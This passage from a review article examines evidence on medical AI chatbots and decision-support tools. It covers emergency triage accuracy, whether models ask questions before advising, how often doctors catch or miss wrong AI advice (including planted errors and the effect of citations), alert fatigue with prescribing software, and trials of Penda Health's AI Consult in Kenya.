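The paper's title claims more than its results support, however. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran some of the prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had published, keeping the requirement to choose a lettered answer. On the symptom-only versions of the two emergencies, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 32 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16. An OpenAI model can therefore pass in this format, so the format alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health failed. Removing the exam-style instructions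 from these prompts helped some models and hurt others. Even with ordinary patient messages, the models chose the wrong level of urgency about 30% of the time.

The replication has weaknesses too. It didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where the researchers work. Language models wrote its cases and graded the free-text answers, and each case consisted of a single message.

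OpenAI objected to the original study on similar grounds. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, the company says it designed the product for follow-up questions that add context, not for a single reply.

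Ramaswamy and colleagues expect models to do no better in real use, because their vignettes were complete and well organised while patients' messages are often neither. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients do misreport symptoms, but that a model in a real conversation can ask about them, so the error rate could be higher or lower than in the vignettes. They are right that the vignettes cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether models ask and whether patients stay to answer.

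### Whether the model asks before it advises

Hua and colleagues studied how such conversations begin by writing four cases in which the patient's first message is vague and the danger becomes clear later. In one, which is almost the runner's case, the patient first writes "leg sore maybe pulled it" and later mentions hormonal contraception and one-sided swelling after a long ride.

In July 2026 they sent these messages to current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no special instructions. All three answered the calf message with home treatment for a strained muscle, such as ice or painkillers, before asking anything about clots. Across the four cases and three models, nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most replies asked useful questions, but often in the same message as the advice, and a patient who felt reassured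 or unwell might stop reading before reaching them. The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three replied to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions.

The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask first about whatever was most likely to change the urgency of the case. With this instruction, no model gave home-care advice in its first reply, but the models did not always ask the right question. In a case that opened with vomiting, the decisive fact was that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply.

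Hua and colleagues chose the cases to expose this problem and ran each combination once, so the counts show that it exists in current models but are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The counts also show that a developer can change whether a model gives advice or asks questions first by adding a few sentences of instruction, without a new model or a doctor.

A far larger experiment supports having software lead the interview. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents that discussed their symptoms. Agents that conducted a dedicated interview before suggesting a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than agents that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. In a blinded comparison, the system's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations.

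This study was more realistic than Bean's in that participants described their own symptoms. But the clinicians could not ask questions, so the comparison doesn't show who takes the better history. The researchers also had to rely on participants to report what a clinician had diagnosed. And they scored the system's list of diagnoses, whereas in Bean's experiment about half of the model's correct suggestions were missing from participants' final answers. A better interview may reduce what is lost when patients describe their case without affecting what is lost after the model responds.

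### A software interview with a doctor watching

Google has tried having a conversational system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), conduct full patient interviews in a clinic. AMIE is built on Google's Gemini models and chooses each question to fill gaps in its current list of possible diagnoses. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the history it has taken and invites the patient to correct it.

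*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if, for example, it could lead to clinical harm. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors, and the patient's own clinician received the transcript before the appointment.

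The supervising physicians never stopped a chat. They made remarks to patients three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which describes the published version, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

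Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointments. A review of their records eight weeks later found that AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and that its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know whose work they were rating scored AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' as similar in quality, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper. The clinicians had usually seen AMIE's list before making their own, so the two lists were not independent.

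AMIE's questioning also revealed concerns that the clinic's booking process had missed. Two further patients wanted help with something other than the complaint on their chart, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study excluded both topics, so these patients took no further part.

These results are encouraging evidence that software can take a history, but much weaker evidence that it can do so safely without a doctor. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so AMIE had little opportunity to make the most dangerous triage error, treating an emergency as less urgent than it is. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer and English as their main language, and the study had no comparison group. The supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be around 3%, which would be a large number of people for a product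 with millions of users. Live supervision takes up a physician for the whole of every chat, though Google has separately tested a less demanding version in which a physician approves AMIE's conclusions later.

### When patients consult a chatbot first

In the AMIE study, the clinic controlled what the software asked and passed the result to the clinician. Many patients will instead consult a chatbot on their own and bring its advice to the appointment. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) studied this at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, where outpatient visits last about nine minutes. In June and early July 2025, they offered a chatbot to a random selection of patients who booked online, for use before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which it was offered.

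Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot were more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly (25%, against 19% of other doctors), but less likely to say that patients followed advice. Neither result is strong. Only 171 doctors answered the survey, and the first group's patients had used the chatbot before only about one in 12 visits, so chance could easily have produced the gap in clarity.

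The patients' own answers also suggest lower adherence. Of those with access to the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Patients with access also found communication with the doctor slightly less smooth, although the doctors thought it had improved. But only 13% of patients answered, and hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered. The chatbot seems to have made patients less willing to defer to the doctor, without measurably changing what they did afterwards.

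Offering patients a chatbot did change what doctors ordered. It reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. These changes match the chatbot's advice in the chat logs. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it usually attached warnings to medicines. It also raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 59% of its replies.

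Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a company can face a claim over a drug it recommended, but it doesn't pay for an unnecessary scan. Six other models showed the same preference for tests, though their caution about medicines varied widely. It is unclear whether patients benefited. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term.

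The logs are also relevant to OpenAI's point about follow-up questions. They contain 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, or about 1.25 per visit, so most patients stopped after one message and reply. A chatbot that gives advice first and asks its questions at the end would rarely have received an answer from these patients. The hospital serves a mainly rural population with little experience of such tools, and more experienced users may behave differently.

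## Checking the answer: what doctors catch and what they miss

A model will sometimes give a wrong answer even when the question is put well. A doctor should be more likely than a patient to notice, because the doctor can check the answer against years of training. Researchers have measured this advantage by showing people AI advice, some of it wrong, and recording who followed it.

### Laypeople and doctors judging skin photographs

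*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) offers the closest comparison of the two groups. It describes two online experiments with 776 people in total. In the first, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They also saw an AI's prediction for each photograph, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also got a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from a large language model.

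The AI raised the laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, although they would have scored 83.3% by copying it. The size of the effect depended on what came with the prediction:

| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
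| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The formats that helped people most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation seems convincing to people who cannot check it because it ties visible features to a conclusion. In one case the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves.

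Written explanations still raised accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 points on average compared with 4.8 for a bare prediction, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way at other error rates, written explanations would stay ahead until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. But most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. That implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas, so the AI spared people false alarms but did little to help them find cancer.

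The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases without the AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. The one weakness was that doctors who saw the AI's answer before forming their own deferred to it more.

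Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a "firewall". Xu argues that experts test the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while for novices the reasoning may itself become part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it less well than it seems to, because these doctors were nearly always wrong without help and so had little accuracy to lose by following bad advice. The laypeople started at around 70% accuracy, so they could lose much more.

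The doctors also passed over a lot of good advice. The right diagnosis appeared on their lists in about 60% of cases, so they must have left out at least a quarter of the AI's right answers. They may have resisted some of the bad advice because they were reluctant to take advice in general.

Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. However, this measure cannot distinguish deference from ignorance, because a student who knows little dermatology will fail the cases the AI gets wrong, with or without following it. Zewe reports for MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the most deferential users also performed worst without AI. That may be true, but the same problem applies,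 since the definition of "deferential" would produce some of this pattern by itself.

### Errors planted in the advice

A better test gives a wrong answer to doctors who could have solved the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a test, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle,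 but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points. Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14 points, which is a statistical model's estimate of the gap if the groups were otherwise alike. With 22 physicians in each group, chance differences between the groups can easily shift the raw gap by a few points.

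Both figures understate the effect of a planted error, because they average over six cases and only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on the other three, each error lowered the score on its case by about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

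The score also covers more than correct diagnoses. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. On the final choice alone, physicians scored 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Everyone in the trial worked with AI, so the trial measures how much errors in the advice lowered scores, but cannot show whether these physicians would have done better without it.

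One objection is that the trial may demonstrate the effect of ordinary misinformation, not automation bias, since a false statement in a referral letter would mislead a doctor too. To show that doctors were misled because the advice came from a machine, a researcher would have to give some of them the same wrong advice from a human source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues labelled identical wrong advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Clinicians were equally accurate under both labels.

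That result favours the objection, but it doesn't show that doctors are an effective safeguard. A wrong answer does as much harm if a doctor accepts it because it is plausible as it does if they accept it because a computer produced it. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models should help if they trust machines too much. But if they are prone to accepting any plausible falsehood, they need an independent way to check answers, and 20 hours of AI training may do little.

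Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested scores that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct scores from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

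This is a much weaker safeguard than the one in Xu's experiment. The radiologists usually gave the right score when nothing misled them, so wrong suggestions could make them less accurate. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often doctors accept right advice and how often they resist wrong advice. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries who assess skin conditions each received 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone first, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their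 own.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of them, 37 improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues then looked only at decisions in which the physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right. When the physician had started out wrong, they switched to CORA's right answer 64.3% of the time, a measure called relative AI reliance. When CORA was wrong, the physician kept their own right answer 64.6% of the time, which is called relative self-reliance. That second figure comes from only 48 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 51% and 78%. A perfect user of the tool would score 100% on both measures.

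The published counts are enough to work out what happened in all 736 decisions:

| At the start | Decisions | Physician ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of them, a catch rate of about 34%. This is much lower than the 64.6% self-reliance rate, which leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician also started out wrong, all of which ended with a wrong answer. CORA was right in the other 644 decisions, and the physicians ended up wrong in 67 of them, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. Overall, the physicians made 128 errors, while copying CORA every time would have produced 92.

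The doctor in the earlier worked example caught 65% of errors and overrode 3% of right answers. These physicians did considerably worse on both counts. Patients would not necessarily have done better using CORA alone, however. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, laypeople left about half of a chatbot's correct suggestions out of their final answers, compared with 10% for the physicians.

### What a citation does to a doctor's judgement

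Companies often present citations as the way to make an AI's answer checkable, and in Chanda's experiment they did help show whether an answer was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. It was therefore sensible for physicians to trust supported answers more.

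Physicians were more likely to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported its answer. Those who had started out wrong switched to CORA's right answer in 77% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% when they did not. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started out right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

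CORA was wrong in those 15 lost cases, so no passage could have shown that it was right. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook a passage on the right subject for proof of the answer. Suppose a model tells the runner's doctor that her calf pain is a muscle strain and cites a guideline on calf strains in runners. The guideline may be genuine and accurate, but it doesn't show whether this patient has a strain or a clot. A doctor who has opened it may still feel that they have checked the answer.

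The evidence that citations caused the change is weaker. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, and the critical comparison is based on 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues do point to earlier research in which non-experts reported more trust in answers with citations, even randomly chosen ones. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

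### Draft replies to patients

Doctors in these experiments had to make a diagnosis, whereas a doctor reviewing a finished draft can complete the task by pressing "send". PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-written reply, which the physician could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

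On average, the 20 physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the four flawed replies. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The average catch rate of one-third is close to the 34% in Chanda's experiment, though the tasks were very different and Biro's study had only 20 participants. The physicians' approval of the drafts suggests that hospitals could overrate such a tool if they evaluate it by asking their staff, since people who miss an error have no reason to mark the tool down for it.

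Doctors in real clinics seem less compliant. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. But frequent editing doesn't establish that doctors catch the errors, because a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone while leaving the wrong dose in place.

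### Answering first, and better explanations

Xu and colleagues recommend having doctors commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, which might make them less likely to defer to it. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the experiment divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, so 19 points corresponds to about four people. After the doctors had considered each case both with and without the AI, the order made no significant difference to their accuracy.

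The physicians in Chanda's study all gave their own answers before seeing CORA's, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Far more errors, 61, came from physicians who started out wrong, saw the right answer and did not adopt it. Answering first may help doctors keep their right answers, but it may also make them less willing to correct wrong ones.

Other evidence on whether the AI or the doctor should go first is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on older diagnostic software, whose suggestions helped when they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. The best order probably depends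 on who is more often right. A doctor who is more accurate than the model on a certain kind of case should answer first, while a doctor who is usually wrong on it has less to lose from seeing the model's answer first.

Making people slow down may not be enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique that prompts people to stop and consider alternatives before settling on a diagnosis, did not reduce errors among medical students. The trial predates chatbots, so it provides little evidence on prompts that target a specific AI recommendation.

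A second possible remedy is to change what the AI shows. Goodman and Morgan had asked for trials of different formats, and Spitzer and colleagues ran one with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five, or with step-by-step reasoning.

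The reasoning group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The other two formats improved accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The list did particularly badly when its first suggestion was wrong. Radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of such cases, depending on whether the explanation with it was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

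Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors, but their own figures give limited support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated the AI's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Most of the reasoning's advantage over a bare answer must therefore have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%, against 75%) and from radiologists being somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all formats, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant.

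Earlier research on explanations was also discouraging. In a vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with a deliberately biased AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living, and by 9.1 points when the AI added image-based explanations. The difference between the two drops could have been chance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors and made no difference to specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased, and having the model reason step by step did not restore it.

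### Which errors get through

In Chanda's experiment, the physicians caught 31 of the 48 errors on questions they had first answered correctly and none of the 44 on questions they had got wrong, which supports the earlier point about shared errors. General practitioners are therefore limited in what they can add to a model's advice on rare skin diseases, however carefully they read it. The result also suggests that a hospital should match reviewers to cases by specialty, since a licence alone doesn't show that the reviewer knows the answer.

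Whether a doctor catches an AI's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. In Xu's experiments, people did much better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or irrelevant features, and the AI did better when the signs of disease were faint. A human reviewer is therefore most useful when something unusual or irrelevant in the image has caused the AI's error. A doctor is less likely to catch the error when the AI has missed a faint sign, because the doctor may miss it too.

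Doctors are more likely to miss errors that take effort to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can check a drug dose against a reference in seconds, but to check a claim that a patient's symptoms make a clot unlikely, they have to reassess the patient.

Omissions are probably even harder to catch. A reply to the runner could describe muscle strains accurately and never mention clots. The doctor would find nothing false in it and would have to think of the missing diagnosis unprompted. Researchers on automation call it an omission error when a person misses something the system failed to flag, and a commission error when a person abandons a correct judgement because of an incorrect automated cue. Qazi's planted errors and Chanda's measure of self-reliance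 mainly concern commission errors, so those results may overstate how well reviewers do when their tools tend to leave things out.

Almost all of these results come from written cases or still images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used fixed text, whereas doctors in a consultation form a view while still asking questions. A doctor with a patient in the room can also examine the patient further or order a scan, and might catch an error that nobody could detect on paper. But doctors in a busy clinic also face time pressure that vignette studies leave out, which may make them more likely to miss errors.

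The error rates were artificial too. The AI was wrong on 12 of 50 mammograms, four of 18 draft replies and, for half of Qazi's physicians, at least three of six cases. Doctors who use a more accurate model will see errors less often and may check for them less carefully, as the mammogram readers did when cancers were rare. The models in these experiments were also weaker than current ones. As models improve, the obvious mistakes are likely to disappear first, and those that remain may be the ones doctors are worst at catching. The experiments were too short to show how a doctor's vigilance changes over months of use, and none measured how wrong answers affected patients' health.

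## Checking every day: alerts, workload and loss of skill in clinics

Prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous orders provides a longer record of how they respond to a tool they use every day under time pressure.

### Why prescribers override most drug warnings

Suppose the runner's scan shows a clot after all, and her doctor prescribes a blood thinner. Her record lists ibuprofen, which she has been taking for her sore calf, and the two drugs together make bleeding more likely. The prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if the order breaks one of its rules. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often giving a reason such as "will monitor" or "patient has tolerated before".

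Prescribers usually override computer alerts. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. Computer logs can undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who seemed to accept a warning later prescribed the same drug again.

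An override can be the right decision. If the runner stopped taking ibuprofen yesterday, the warning is out of date. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against patients' records. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of warning. In a study of outpatients, Nanji and colleagues judged 92% of overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but only 12% for drug interaction warnings. A hospital study by Nanji and colleagues put the figure for drug interaction warnings at 62%. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that prescribers are careless or that the warnings are useless.

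Reviewers approved the smallest overall share of overrides in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers three years of warnings about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78% of these warnings, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical and every accepted warning was sound, prescribers acted on about 28% of the warnings that deserved action. That is close to the catch rates of about one-third in the experiments by Chanda and Biro, although here the software had already pointed out the problem.

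The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss warnings without reading them. The kidney study fits this. Prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer of these warnings overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 who triggered more overrode 90.5%. But the prescribers who triggered more may also have more patients with kidney disease and know better when a warning doesn't apply.

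Alert fatigue makes it hard to improve safety by adding warnings. A hospital that sets its software to flag every possible danger also gets more false alarms, and prescribers may then miss a serious warning among the trivial ones. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

### What pharmacists and nurses catch

Hospital staff also check prescriptions, and their record gives a baseline for human review without AI. The classic study is Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*. For six months in 1993, nurse investigators visited 11 units in two American hospitals at least daily, read patients' records and asked staff about mistakes. They counted only errors that injured a patient or could have.

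| Stage | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |

Nurses caught 86% of the errors that were intercepted, and pharmacists caught 12%. Catch rates depend mainly on how many people handle the drug after the mistake. A doctor's order still has to pass a pharmacist and a nurse, but usually nobody checks the nurse at the bedside. Part of the gap between the catch rates for doctors' and nurses' errors comes from the method, because Leape and colleagues also counted an error against pharmacists or nurses who let a doctor's mistake through. But that rule added at most 70 errors, and even if all 70 belonged to the last stage, fewer than 4% of nurses' own errors would have been caught.

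Staff caught 70% of the wrong doses that doctors ordered but only 35% of doctors' other errors. Staff can easily look up a dose, but a poor choice of drug may look normal. All these rates are probably too high, because the count missed errors that nobody noticed and that left no trace in the record.

Newer data show the same weakness at the final step. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 reports from South Korea. Pharmacists or patients caught 88% of these errors before anyone took the medicine, but that isn't the share of all errors caught, because pharmacists can report only the errors that somebody noticed. Dispensing, the pharmacists' own step, accounted for 7% of all reported errors but 73% of the harmful ones.

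Pharmacists checking prescriptions find problems much more often than a doctor checking a very accurate model would. At a Saudi hospital described in *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation*, 52 pharmacists intervened 14,144 times on about 156,000 orders in three months, or roughly once in every 11 orders. A doctor reviewing a model that is wrong 1% of the time would find a problem in fewer than 1 in 100 answers, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear.

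AHRQ's *Medication Administration Safety* (2008), a chapter in a US government handbook for nurses, notes that prescribers sometimes respond aggressively to questions about an order, which may discourage nurses and pharmacists from asking again. Reviewing AI may be easier in this respect, because a model doesn't get angry when a reviewer rejects its answer.

### A model that checks the clinician

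At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a model checks the clinician's work, rather than the reverse. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, then complete a supervised internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the studies described here. Whenever an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the officer can open, and red brings up a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

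*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tried to avoid alert fatigue. An earlier version of the tool ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Early tests of the automatic version produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule for history but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It also moved the checks earlier in the visit, because officers found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

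From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study that covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a first month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

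Many errors remained even with the tool. It prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the raters found such errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. The raters applied a demanding standard, counting patient education and follow-up instructions as part of treatment. Their ratings were also uncertain, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

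*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

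Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of the officers with AI. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). Adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but chance could explain this difference.

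The recorded number of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted estimate is a 23% decrease. The two results probably differ because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If patients at such clinics had worse outcomes for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives the adjusted estimate as the result.

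### Why fewer errors did not produce measurably healthier patients

Officers can make better decisions without a visible change in treatment failures, because most errors in primary care do no obvious harm within two weeks. The raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of the patients in the trial. Even if every failure had followed an error, fewer than one error in 25 would have led to a failure. At that rate, preventing seven errors in every 100 visits would prevent two or three failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate was five fewer per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a drop of ten per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

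Some benefits would also appear too late for a trial like this one to count. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard the sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and such a trial could have recorded a successful visit.

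Another explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care, which probably accounts for some of the measured improvement. Both panels judged decisions from what the officers had written, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the first study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. The trial's more concrete measures changed little. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high temperature, compared with 79% for the others, and they were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition.

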